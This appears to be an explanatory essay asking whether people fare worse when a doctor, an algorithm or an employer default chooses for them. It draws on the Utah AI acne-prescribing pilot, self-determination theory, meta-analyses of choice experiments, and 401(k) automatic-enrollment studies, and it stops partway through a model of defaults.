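# Whether outcomes get worse when an optimizer chooses on people's behalf

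## What is compared when someone else chooses for you

Doctors choose treatments for patients, officials choose projects for towns, and pension schemes choose funds for savers who never express a view. Computer programs now make some of these choices too. An *optimizer* is any person, institution, rule or machine that picks the option it predicts will be best for someone else. Researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and political science have asked whether people get worse results when an optimizer picks than when they pick for themselves. The question is harder to answer when the option would be the same either way.

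In October 2026 a Utah company, Nolla Health, announced that the state had authorized its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. The patient scans their face with a phone app and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne's severity and, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), recommends medication from a list of eight approved topical treatments. According to Leib's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026), two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, a physician reviews each case afterward. Later, physicians review only a tenth of prescriptions each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The Utah Office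 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months. It grants only regulatory relief and does not endorse the technology.

The app could instead show a patient the eight treatments, with their benefits and side effects, and let her pick. If she picked the cream that the software would have prescribed, her skin might or might not clear better because she had chosen it herself. If she picked a different cream, whatever she gained from getting the one she wanted would have to be weighed against the software's better knowledge of acne. The software's agreement with physicians is evidence about the quality of its picks, but not about either of these effects of letting her choose.

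### Arrangements between the two extremes

Few real decisions are purely the optimizer's or purely the person's. From least to most control for the person, the usual arrangements are these:

- *Imposed choice*: the optimizer picks, and the person gets the result.
- *Imposed choice with reasons*: the optimizer picks and explains why.
- *Voice*: the person gets a hearing before the optimizer decides, but cannot settle the matter.
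- *Default with opt-out*: the optimizer's pick takes effect unless the person acts to change it.
- *Recommendation*: the optimizer proposes, and nothing happens until the person accepts.
- *Joint decision*: the two settle it together. In medicine this is *shared decision-making*, in which the clinician brings the evidence and the patient brings the values.
- *Unaided self-choice*: the person picks without advice.

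*Decision control* means the power to settle or veto a decision. The person lacks it under imposed choice and under voice, but has it, at least formally, under the default and every arrangement after it.

Giving reasons for a decision doesn't change who makes it, but it can change what the person affected knows. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, a patient who hopes to live long enough to see her granddaughter born, and Bob, her doctor, who has a treatment recommendation from an algorithm that gives no reasons. The recommendation may well suit Alice's values, but nothing in it helps her find out whether it does.

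The qualification "on paper" matters because a recommendation that people may refuse can often work like an imposed choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority even if a manager signs every decision. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI recommendation or work the problem out alone, which takes effort. A perfectly rational person accepts whenever the expected gain from overriding is smaller than the effort, even if the AI is no more accurate than they are. High stakes reduce this deference, but in the model it disappears only when working alone takes no effort.

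Joint decisions require more from both the clinician and the patient. *Shared Decision Making*, a guide for clinicians, divides the process into three steps: telling the patient that there is a choice, describing the options, and helping the patient explore preferences and decide. Clinicians often use a *patient decision aid*, which is a leaflet, video or web tool that describes benefits and harms and helps patients work out what matters to them.

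Designers of AI agents have a similar scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts systems by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The framework lists keeping approvers from disengaging and approving everything without scrutiny as an open problem, which is another case of the effort problem.

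### What the studies measure

Studies of these arrangements use at least five outcomes. *Satisfaction* is how people rate the decision or the way it was made. *Uptake* is whether they start on the chosen option, and *adherence* is how closely they follow it after starting. *The result itself* might be clearer skin, lower blood sugar, or a well that gives water. *Durability* is how long people keep to a decision or maintain its result. For medicines, *Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance* sets out a European taxonomy that defines most of these outcomes more precisely. Treatment begins with initiation, the first dose. Implementation is the match between the doses taken and the doses prescribed. Discontinuation is the end of therapy, and persistence is the time from the first dose to the last.

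An arrangement can improve one of these measures without improving another. *The impact of shared decision-making on the treatment of anxiety* reviewed six randomized trials with 1,834 participants who had anxiety or depressive disorders. Satisfaction improved in four of the trials, and anxiety symptoms fell in one. *A systematic review of the effects of shared decision-making*, which covers South Korean health care, includes a study in which patients learned more about a screening test and became less willing to have it. That may have been a sound decision, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured uptake.

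A recent trial in depression shows that the measured benefit of a decision aid can depend on which outcome is compared and when. PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* that it predicts, for each drug and patient, how far symptoms will fall, how likely the patient is to stop taking the drug, and which side effects will occur. The tool weights these equally in its score, then adjusts the ranking according to which side effects would bother the patient most. The doctor and patient make the final choice from the list. The trial compared this with usual care in 520 adults, and HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* gives the results. At eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their drug,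 against 27% under usual care, but depressive symptoms did not differ between the groups. By 24 weeks, symptoms differed by about two points on a 27-point scale, though only about half the participants had a score by then.

The trial did not establish why the tool helped. The tool may have found better drugs, or drugs that patients liked better, or patients may have gained from taking part in the decision. Cipriani, who led the trial, told HCPLive that its design could not separate the effect of better-matched drugs from the effect of sharing the decision. Distinguishing these effects requires some notation.

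### The comparison in symbols

Fix a single outcome and measure it in points. Let *s* be the option the person prefers, and let q(s) be its quality, meaning the score it gives when someone simply assigns it, before any bonus for its being the preferred one. The *match effect*, m, is the difference in results between receiving the option one prefers and receiving another, whoever picked it. The *choosing effect*, c, is the further difference made by having picked the option oneself, with the option held fixed. A person who chooses for themselves then gets

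q(s) + m + c.

An optimizer picks some option *o*. If o is not the preferred option, the person gets q(o) and nothing more. If o happens to be s, the person gets q(s) + m. So when the two options differ, the optimizer does better only if

q(o) − q(s) > m + c,

and when they coincide, only c is at stake.

Suppose, for illustration, that q(s) = 50, m = 4 and c = 1, so that self-choice yields 55. If an optimizer picks a different option with a quality of 56, the outcome is one point better than self-choice. If that option has a quality of 53, the outcome is two points worse, even though the option's quality is three points higher than that of the one the person wanted. If the optimizer picks the option the person wanted, the outcome is 54, one point worse than self-choice.

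The optimizer with the 53-point option has made an avoidable mistake. With accurate information about what the person preferred and how much that was worth, it would have assigned the preferred option and got 54. An optimizer that has the correct q, s and m can always take the larger of q(o) and q(s) + m, so it never falls short of self-choice by more than c. Any loss beyond c comes from bad information about the options or the person, and better information can in principle remove it. But even a perfect optimizer cannot supply c, the choosing effect, because it arises only when the person does the picking. Much of the disagreement over optimizers is about how large c is.

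Persuasion also changes the total. If an explanation leads the patient to prefer the 56-point option, she gets the match effect too, which brings the total to 60, or 61 if she then picks the option herself. In this way, joint decisions can beat both imposed and unaided choices, provided that the reasons given change what people want.

Both m and c may be zero, or negative for someone who frets over decisions and later regrets them. They can also differ between outcomes. A large match effect on satisfaction would be unsurprising, but *Taking a chance*, a paper on trial design, describes a weight-loss trial in which patients' preferences affected weight, cholesterol, glucose and insulin. One possible reason is that people comply better with a treatment they wanted.

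Quality also depends on what one counts. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, ranked them by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life. For a patient who cares more about comfort than about extra months, a high score on that scale is little evidence of q.

Some people have no preferred option. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, cite a trial in which 69% of the patients who could choose their treatment had no preference between the two on offer. They note that other patients want the doctor to decide, or lack the information or confidence to choose for themselves. For a patient who is truly indifferent, m is zero, and the optimizer needs only a small advantage in quality to produce a better outcome.

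The sum also leaves out the time and strain of deciding, which count against choosing for oneself. If that burden is as bad for the patient as losing one point, it cancels the whole choosing effect in the example. The burden varies a good deal with the arrangement. PETRUSHKA takes about three minutes of a consultation, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*. Reading up on sixteen antidepressants without help would take longer.

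### Why choosers and non-choosers are hard to compare

Comparing people who chose with people who did not is a poor way to measure c because of *selection*, the error of crediting the act of choosing with results that come from who chose or from what they chose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that acne patients who ask to pick their own cream average 60 points and patients who leave it to the software average 54. The patients who asked may be more diligent and would have scored four points higher with any cream. They may also have picked creams that are two points better. Together, these differences would explain the whole six-point gap without any effect from m or c.

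Statisticians have a model for part of this. Following earlier work by Rücker, Walter and colleagues write a patient's outcome as

Y = μ + τ + ν + π + ε,

where μ is an overall average and ε is chance. The treatment effect τ corresponds roughly to q. The selection effect ν captures the fact that people who would choose treatment A may do better or worse than people who would choose B, whichever treatment they get. The preference effect π depends on whether the treatment a patient gets is the one they prefer, and so it corresponds to m. The model has no term for having done the choosing. If c exists, it ends up inside the estimate of π.

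Observational findings on shared decisions are inconsistent, as one would expect if selection were at work. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a study that associated shared decision-making with greater patient engagement and, through it, with better adherence and lower blood sugar. It also cites a meta-analysis of 16 diabetes studies that found little evidence of this link. In cancer care, *Understanding the influences and impact of patient‐clinician communication in cancer care* connects the favourable findings with studies that asked patients whether decisions had been shared. A patient who is pleased with her care may well report both that her doctor involved her and that she is satisfied, in which case the correlation would not show what involvement does.

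Researchers use randomization to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the option chosen. In a *doubly randomized preference trial*, they first randomly assign people to have a choice of treatment or no choice, then randomly assign the no-choice group to treatments. In some voting experiments, a computer overrides the vote at random, so some groups get a rule they voted for and others get the same rule without having chosen it.

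### Four views

People who think choosing for oneself improves results expect c to be positive and large enough to matter, mainly because people work harder at what they have picked and stick with it longer. Defenders of good optimizers reply that most people choose rather badly, and that the gain in quality from an expert or a well-built algorithm will often exceed m + c. A third view, drawn from research on fair procedures, is that most of the benefit of choosing comes from being heard, because people who get a proper hearing accept a decision and carry it out about as well as people who control it. Finally, some philosophers hold that the right to choose is valuable in itself, so taking a decision away from a competent adult can wrong them even if c is zero and the optimizer's option is better.

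## The view that choosing for oneself improves results

The fullest argument for a positive choosing effect comes from *self-determination theory*, an account of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1980s. They argue that people who choose what they do come to want to do it, so they try harder and keep going after any outside pressure has gone.

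### From choice to persistence

The theory starts from the idea that people have three psychological needs: autonomy, the sense that their actions are their own; competence, the sense that they can bring about the results they want; and relatedness, the sense that the people around them accept and care about them. Deci and Ryan hold that people become better motivated when a doctor, teacher or employer meets these needs.

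Motives lie along a scale. Take a patient whose doctor has told her to walk for half an hour a day. If she sees no point in it and doesn't intend to do it, the theory calls her state amotivation. She may walk because her husband nags her (external regulation) or because she would feel guilty if she didn't (introjected regulation). She may think her health is worth the trouble (identified regulation), or being active may have become part of who she is (integrated regulation). Or she may enjoy walking (intrinsic motivation). Internalization is the movement from external pressure toward full acceptance. Researchers usually call motives based on pressure or guilt *controlled motivation*, and those based on value or enjoyment *autonomous motivation*.

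*A randomized controlled trial to evaluate self-determination theory for exercise adherence* predicts that when a practitioner supports a patient's autonomy, the patient's autonomous motivation and confidence in her own ability both rise, which helps her keep up the new behavior. Offering a choice is one way to support autonomy. If a patient walks only because a nurse phones every week, she has no reason to continue once the calls stop, unless she has come to value walking itself. *Communication style and exercise compliance in physiotherapy (CONNECT)*, which describes a trial in patients with back pain, makes the same prediction about clinicians who meet their patients' needs. On this account, the benefit of choosing for oneself should be clearest in whether the behavior lasts, some time after the doctor or program is no longer involved.

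### Endorsing without choosing

The theory's founders, Deci and Ryan, came close to equating autonomy with choice in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (1987), where they explained supporting autonomy as promoting choice. Their later definitions depend on whether a person endorses what she does. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) describes the opposite of autonomy as regulation without self-endorsement, and Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe an autonomous person as willingly engaged in what she does, with awareness and congruence.

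People can endorse something they did not choose. Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain*, give the example of someone who keeps to a hard diet and exercise regimen because he understands and accepts its value for his health. He follows it autonomously, even though he doesn't enjoy it and a doctor may well have designed it. They add that a smoker who understands the advice to quit and decides to keep smoking is also acting autonomously.

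If an optimizer explains its pick well enough for the person to endorse it, the theory predicts much of the same effort and persistence. It predicts the same for a goal that a manager assigns with a convincing reason. The theory holds that endorsement improves results. Whether picking the option oneself adds anything further is a separate empirical question, which c stands for.

### Experiments on choice

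Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, pooled 41 experiments from the United States and Canada. In a typical one, Zuckerman and colleagues (1978) let some participants choose three puzzles out of six and assigned three to the others. In a free period afterward, when nobody was asking them to continue, those who had chosen their puzzles kept working on them for longer.

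Across all the experiments, choice raised intrinsic motivation by 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36), which puts the average chooser above about 64% of the people who had no choice. Choice raised effort by 0.28 and task performance by 0.36. Its effect on what people had learned afterward was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures come from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to another. Patall and colleagues also report a fixed-effect model, which assumes a single true effect, but the random-effects model seems better here because the results varied far more than chance would produce.

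Some of this effect is probably publication bias. The average effect was 0.46 in published experiments and 0.26 in unpublished ones. When Patall and colleagues added estimates of the missing studies' results, the overall effect fell to between 0.21 and 0.24, which is still clearly positive.

The most useful experiments for estimating c used *yoking*, in which each participant without a choice receives whatever some chooser picked. Both groups then do the same set of tasks, so differences in quality cancel out. The average effect in the 21 yoked samples was 0.51, larger than in other designs. But yoking does not remove the match effect, m, because a chooser gets the puzzle she wanted, while her partner gets that same puzzle whatever he would have preferred. The gap between the groups therefore includes m as well as c, so it is an upper limit on c unless getting one's preferred option does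 harm.

The size of the gap may also depend on what happened to the people without a choice. Some stated a preference and then received something else, while others received a task without knowing that there were alternatives. The fixed-effect model shows a larger benefit of choosing when the comparison group had options taken away, so part of the measured benefit would come from that group's resentment. The random-effects model shows no reliable difference. Patall and colleagues raise the possibility that having no choice is harmless as long as people do not notice it, but they could not settle this with their data because few studies measured motivation beforehand.

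Payment seems to matter more. When experimenters gave a reward unrelated to the choice, choosing made no difference (d = −0.02, from five samples), and both models give this result. Deci and Ryan would expect this, since they think people experience rewards as a form of control. The benefit of choosing may therefore not carry over to paid work.

### Small choices and large ones

Patall and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.61, for choices that had no bearing on the substance of the task, such as the name of a character in a mathematics game or the music at an aerobics class. The effect was 0.33 for choosing something that affected learning, 0.26 for choosing between versions of an activity, and 0.20 for choosing which activity to do. If people benefit from choice because it gives them control over something that matters, we would expect nearly the reverse, with important choices helping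 most.

The number of choices mattered too. A single choice raised motivation by 0.23, two to four choices by 0.63, and five or more by 0.45. The difference between one choice and two to four is reliable in both models, but the drop at five or more is reliable only in the fixed-effect model.

Patall and colleagues offer several explanations for why trivial choices have such strong effects. Such choices give people a feeling of autonomy for little effort. Picking a name or a song may also let people express who they are. Or the effect may come from the comparison group again, since people can usually imagine a good reason for a teacher to assign the exercise but hardly any for her to assign the pen's color.

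Taken at face value, the finding challenges the view that the benefit comes from control over the substance of a decision, which is convenient for optimizers. An acne app could use its better knowledge to pick the cream and let the patient choose the time of day and the style of the reminder. This would keep most of the motivational benefit without lowering the quality of the treatment decision.

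Under the random-effects model, the differences between types of choice could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Experiments with trivial choices also tended to offer more choices and to use yoking, both of which are associated with larger effects, so it is hard to say which feature was responsible. A 2003 experiment by Reeve and colleagues, which compared kinds of choice directly, points the other way. Some participants could choose only between versions of an activity, while others could also control how they worked, including their pace. Patall and colleagues calculated that the first arrangement raised motivation by 0.19 and the second by 1.04, a large difference, though each comparison had only 44 people. But in an experiment by Flowerday and Schraw, students who set their own pace spent less time studying than students whose pace the experimenter set.

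*Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* reports four experiments that used a physically tiring task disguised as a simple video game. They varied how much effort the game required and whether players had a free choice, a restricted choice or none. When the game demanded effort, an illusion of control did not reliably raise motivation, and players seemed to need actual control over the effort to offset its demotivating effect. However, illusory control did help motivate players who had come to associate it with free choice.

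These results may be compatible. A trivial choice could be enough to make a short, fairly pleasant game more enjoyable, while a demanding task requires control over the demands themselves. Taking a drug with side effects or exercising every day for a year seems much more like the tiring game. If so, letting the optimizer make the important decisions and leaving the person the trivial ones would fail where adherence is hardest.

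Pressure also weakens the effect. In some of the experiments, researchers steered choosers toward one option so that everyone would do the same task, by hinting that it would be helpful or by making the alternatives dull. The average effect in these experiments was 0.20, compared with 0.51 in the yoked designs. A recommendation that people feel they must accept could lose much of the benefit in the same way.

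### Whether the benefit lasts

Nearly all of these experiments lasted only one or a few sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether the effects last. Health programs based on the theory ran longer. Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled 73 experimental studies of such programs, with 30,088 participants. Most programs aimed to increase physical activity; others dealt with diet, smoking or disease management. The average program lasted about four and a half months, and the final follow-up took place from one week to 30 months after the program ended. The table shows the programs' effects in g, a measure of effect size similar to d, with 95% confidence intervals.

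| Outcome | End of program | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous motivation | 0.30 (0.17 to 0.42), 37 studies | 0.18 (0.00 to 0.36), 14 studies |
| Health behavior | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.57), 49 studies | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.38), 28 studies |
| Physical health | 0.04 (−0.15 to 0.23), 16 studies | 0.28 (0.03 to 0.53), 14 studies |
| Psychological health | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.45), 22 studies | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.36), 10 studies |

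The behavior figures are the best evidence here for the prediction about persistence. People in the programs were still doing better than the comparison groups at follow-up, although the effect was more than a third smaller. This comparison is rough because fewer studies measured behavior at follow-up, and those studies may not be typical of the rest. Physical health improved only later, which is plausible because blood pressure takes time to respond to changed habits. But when Ntoumanis and colleagues removed an outlying study, the follow-up effect on physical health was no longer distinguishable from zero.

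These estimates are probably too high. Studies without random assignment found much larger effects on behavior at the end of the program than randomized trials did, and there were signs that small studies inflated the average. Deci and Ryan are also among the review's ten authors. This is a reason to look for a second estimate, but not to dismiss the review, which itself reports the null results and the signs of bias.

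Sheeran, Wright and colleagues (2020) provide one, restricted to randomized trials, in *Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change*. Neither of the theory's founders is an author, though Ntoumanis is. Across 65 tests, the average effect on behavior was d = 0.23, with effects between 0.16 and 0.29 for exercise, sedentary behavior, diet, alcohol and smoking. After correction for publication and small-sample bias, the average was still at least 0.15. At d = 0.15, the average participant does better than about 56% of the comparison group. The effect is real and may be well worth having from a cheap program, but an optimizer would not need a very large advantage in quality to outweigh it.

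### Does autonomous motivation carry the effect?

Sheeran and colleagues also found that autonomous motivation and perceived competence *mediated* the effect on behavior, meaning that the statistics were consistent with the programs changing these two things, which then changed behavior. In a follow-up paper, *Does Increasing Autonomous Motivation or Perceived Competence Lead to Health Behavior Change?*, Sheeran, Wright and colleagues (2021) found that programs meant to raise autonomous motivation or competence raised autonomous motivation in only 31% of tests. Behavior changed by 0.47 where autonomous motivation rose and by 0.13 where it did not.

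The theory predicts that pattern, which would be unexpected if autonomous motivation made no difference. But the researchers randomized the programs, not the motivation. The programs that raised motivation may have had better staff, or participants who were more ready to change, and either would improve behavior directly. A change in behavior can also change motivation. Someone who notices that she has been exercising for two months may start to say that she values exercise.

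In the data of Ntoumanis and colleagues, programs with larger effects on autonomous motivation did not reliably have larger effects on behavior until the reviewers removed one outlying study. They also describe a 2012 review by Ng and colleagues of 184 mostly non-experimental data sets, in which a sense of competence predicted autonomous motivation considerably better than a sense of autonomy did (standardized coefficients of 0.35 and 0.13).

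Even a perfect demonstration of mediation would not determine c. It would show that people do more when they act willingly, but not that choosing made them willing, since a good explanation or a kind nurse might make them just as willing.

### Choice as one ingredient among many

The health programs cannot separate these possibilities, because almost all of them combined choice with other things. The overview *Self-determination theory* describes a typical trial with 86 dental patients. Those in the program spent an hour with a hygienist who acknowledged their feelings about their teeth, explained why prevention matters and offered them options for preventive care. She also demonstrated brushing and flossing, had them practice, and told them she was confident they could keep it up. The comparison group got usual care. Any difference between the groups might come from the options or just as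 easily from another part of the program, such as learning to floss.

The reviews tried to separate the effects of individual techniques statistically. Gillison, Rouse and colleagues (2019), in *A meta analysis of techniques to promote motivation*, coded 74 studies for 18 techniques, including choice, and could not identify any single technique that made a meaningful difference to whether people felt their needs were met. They concluded that a combination might be necessary. Ntoumanis and colleagues compared programs that offered choices with programs that did not. The coefficients for health behavior were negative but not statistically significant, at −0.05 at the end of the programs and −0.20 at follow-up. Expressing confidence that the person could succeed was associated with a larger effect on behavior at follow-up.

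I would not read much into the negative signs, since the programs differed in many other ways and such comparisons can easily miss a small effect. Still, a substantial c ought to appear here if anywhere in the health evidence, and it doesn't. A more direct test comes from trials that randomly assign patients either to choose a treatment or to be given one.

### When somebody else's choice works better

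The most serious challenge to the view comes from an experiment in which some children did best when they believed that their mothers had chosen for them. In the first of two studies in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) had Anglo American and Asian American children solve anagrams. Some children picked the category from a list of six, while others were told that the experimenter or their mother had picked it. In this yoked design, the children without a choice actually worked on categories that other children had picked. The groups therefore differed in who the children thought had chosen, and the mothers' knowledge of their children cannot explain the result.

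Anglo American children spent far more free time on the anagrams when they had chosen for themselves than when the experimenter or their mother had chosen. Asian American children also did better choosing for themselves than when the experimenter chose (d = 1.15 by Patall and colleagues' calculation), but they did better still when their mother chose. Compared with that group, the effect of choosing for oneself was −1.06, and the effect on performance was −1.15. The second study found a similar pattern when trusted peers chose.

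Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom?*, explain this by a cultural difference in whom people see as acting. People in cultures that stress independence see themselves as acting individually, while people in cultures that stress interdependence see the group as acting. A child in an interdependent culture would then feel that a mother's choice was made by "us", and would not feel a loss of control.

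The effects are suspiciously large. Each comparison involved about 35 children, and the effects for the Anglo American children exceeded 2.5 standard deviations, so extreme that Patall and colleagues trimmed them before averaging. A 2004 study by D'Ailly found a more typical effect. North American children who chose which foreign color words to learn reported 0.34 standard deviations more interest than children for whom someone important to them had chosen, but they did not learn more.

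A later study of Chinese students supports the finding in part. In a 2005 dissertation that Patall and colleagues summarize, Bao found that students were more likely to take up a word-search task when their mothers or teachers had chosen it. Students who were not close to their mothers or teachers reported more intrinsic motivation when they had chosen for themselves, but those who were close to their mothers did not.

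Self-determination theorists reply that a child who trusts her mother can wholeheartedly endorse her mother's choice, and so act autonomously. That seems right to me, but it requires them to accept that c can be zero or negative when the person trusts whoever is choosing, and that their theory's real prediction is about trust and endorsement. Few optimizers have a mother's standing, however. A health app or a pension scheme is more like the experimenter, whose choices led to worse results than the children's own in both groups.

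## The view that a good optimizer does better

An optimizer may not need a mother's standing if its choices are good enough. People misjudge what will suit them, put off decisions they intend to make, and often know less than a specialist. Some choices are also so painful that making them is itself harmful. Defenders of optimizers think a well-informed chooser can correct for these problems well enough to outweigh m + c, the match and choosing effects together. If the optimizer's pick is only a default, anyone with a strong preference can still opt out. The optimizer then decides mainly for people who have no firm view or would never have got around to choosing.

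### Statistical rules and expert judgment

Some evidence for this view comes from research on prediction. Suppose a clinic wants to know which patients will relapse. A psychologist can read each file and form an opinion, or a formula can give fixed weights to a few facts, such as age and previous episodes, and add them up. Researchers call the first method clinical prediction and the second mechanical prediction.

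*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior that compared clinical judgment with mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The margin is not large, but a formula takes little effort to run, so there would be reason to use one even if it were only as accurate as a clinician.

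These studies measure only how accurate a prediction is, not whether the predicted outcome is the one the patient cares about most. They also compare formulas with experts, not with the patients themselves, who may know things that are not in their files. Most importantly, they don't measure how people respond to having a choice made for them. A patient who resents the formula's choice may stop taking the drug, and a study of predictive accuracy would not detect this. The research is good evidence that an optimizer's q can be high and that a rule may be a better optimizer than a doctor, but it is not evidence about m or c.

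### Automatic enrollment

Retirement saving is a better test because employers' records track people for years after someone else has made a choice for them. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan that an employee funds with a percentage of her salary. The employer often adds a matching contribution, such as 50 cents for each dollar up to some limit. Under standard enrollment, a new employee saves nothing in the plan until she signs up. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs her up at a default contribution rate, puts the money in a default fund, and lets her change either or leave the plan.

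Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after a company switched to automatic enrollment. Participation was much higher under automatic enrollment; according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, it more than doubled among new hires. A large share of those hired after the switch also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

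Later studies found that automatic enrollment raised participation elsewhere too. In a review, Laibson, Madrian and Choi put the rise at 26 to 91 percentage points. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, report that about three-quarters of participants under automatic enrollment at first keep both the default contribution rate and the default fund.

Most of this evidence compares people hired at different times, but there is also a randomized experiment. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Default enrollment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching incentive would have. They conclude that people stayed with the default mainly because they gave too much weight to the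 present and because thinking through the alternatives took effort.

The default also leads some employees to save less than they would have without it, such as one who would have signed up at 6% on her own but stays at a 3% default. According to Chicago Booth, employees who stay at the default rate often miss part of the employer's match.

### How much of the gain lasts

High participation in the first year does not guarantee much more money at retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed employees at nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Under automatic escalation, the contribution rate rises by one percent of pay each year unless the employee objects. The new policies covered only people hired after a certain date, so Choi and colleagues could compare 62,430 people hired in the year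 after that date with 55,937 hired in the year before it.

They worked out how much each person would have built up by the time she left the firm, assuming a 5% annual return and subtracting withdrawals and any matching money she forfeited. Then they converted that sum into the constant contribution rate that would have produced it. A simple projection from the first year, with 85% of employees accepting escalation, implies that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the estimate falls to 0.6% when later behavior is included.

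The gain shrinks for several reasons. Employees who had to sign up for themselves closed much of the gap by enrolling and raising their contributions over time. Escalation was also less popular than earlier research had suggested. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and only 29% accepted the third. Many people changed jobs before their employer's matching contributions had *vested*, or become theirs to keep. People who left took 42% of their balances in cash.

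Of the four firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, one had the highest default contribution rate, 5% of pay, but the smallest gain. Its employees already saved a good deal. Total contributions under automatic enrollment were higher by 2.3% of income at the opt-out deadline, but by only 0.6% at the end of the first year. Choi and colleagues suspect that the default led some people to contribute at a lower rate than they would otherwise have chosen.

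The withdrawals give little sign that people withdraw savings more readily because they had not chosen to save. Self-determination theorists argue that people stick with what they have chosen, and this choosing effect should make employees quicker to spend savings that an employer set aside for them. Employees under the automatic policies did cash out a share of their balances about nine percentage points larger than the comparison group did, but the difference was small among people with balances of similar size. Automatic enrollment creates many small accounts, and employers could close any account under $1,000 and send the employee a check without her consent. The policies also bring in people who were never keen to save, who would probably withdraw more whoever had made the decision.

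A gain of 0.6% of income is not trivial either. At the firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, it amounted to 19% of what the comparison group saved. At the three firms that introduced enrollment and escalation together, the gain was 0.8% of income, or 22% of the comparison group's savings. Adding escalation to existing automatic enrollment raised savings by only 0.2% of income. Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people repeat the same behavior in every later job. But *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) had already found a gain of similar size. Eight years after hiring, balances were higher by 4% to 5% of first-year pay, roughly what 0.6% a year would add up to before investment returns.

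The average effect also doesn't show who benefits. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. He found that automatic enrollment produced large gains in saving after 12 months and modest ones after 36, but still made saving noticeably less unequal. In an earlier version of the paper, he concluded that the policy improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution. The case is weaker if the policymaker only wants workers to get what they would have picked, because most eventually get that anyway.

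Saving more is not always better for the saver. Choi and colleagues cite a large study in which extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrollment created. But in that study, automatically enrolled people were also less likely to get into financial distress.

### Requiring people to decide

If delay is the main problem, an employer can deal with it without choosing for anyone. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial services company that had done this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). Ignoring it carried no penalty, but it came in a packet with legally required forms, and only about 5% of employees failed to return it. The company then moved to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

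Three months after hiring, 69% of employees who had to decide were in the plan, against 41% of those who could wait. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. By the ninth month, employees who had to decide were contributing an average of 4.8% of pay, counting those who contributed nothing. The others took more than 33 months to reach that average.

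The deadline doesn't seem to have made employees choose badly. They picked rates similar to those that comparable employees reached after 30 months under the telephone system. Their choices also varied less once Carroll and colleagues allowed for age, sex, marital status and pay, which suggests that they were not picking at random. The employees were not randomly assigned to the two systems, however, and the switch from paper to telephone may itself have had an effect. Under the paper system, employees who declined also expected to wait until January for another chance to join, but that alone can't explain a gap that lasted for years.

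Carroll and colleagues then built a model to work out when an employer should set a default and when it should require a decision. A worker starts at the default rate d, while her ideal rate is r. In every period that she stays at the default she loses

L = κ(r − d)²,

where κ is a constant that sets how much a mismatch matters. A worker twice as far from her ideal rate loses four times as much. She can stop the loss by switching, but switching takes effort, and the amount varies at random from one period to the next. She also multiplies all future costs by a factor β. If β is 1, she weighs future costs and present effort equally. If β is below 1, she is *present-biased*: she puts off the effort even when acting now would be better for her in the long run.

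She switches as soon as the effort falls below some cutoff. If p is the chance of that happening in any one period, her expected total cost, judged without present bias, is

(average effort when she switches) + L(1 − p)/p.

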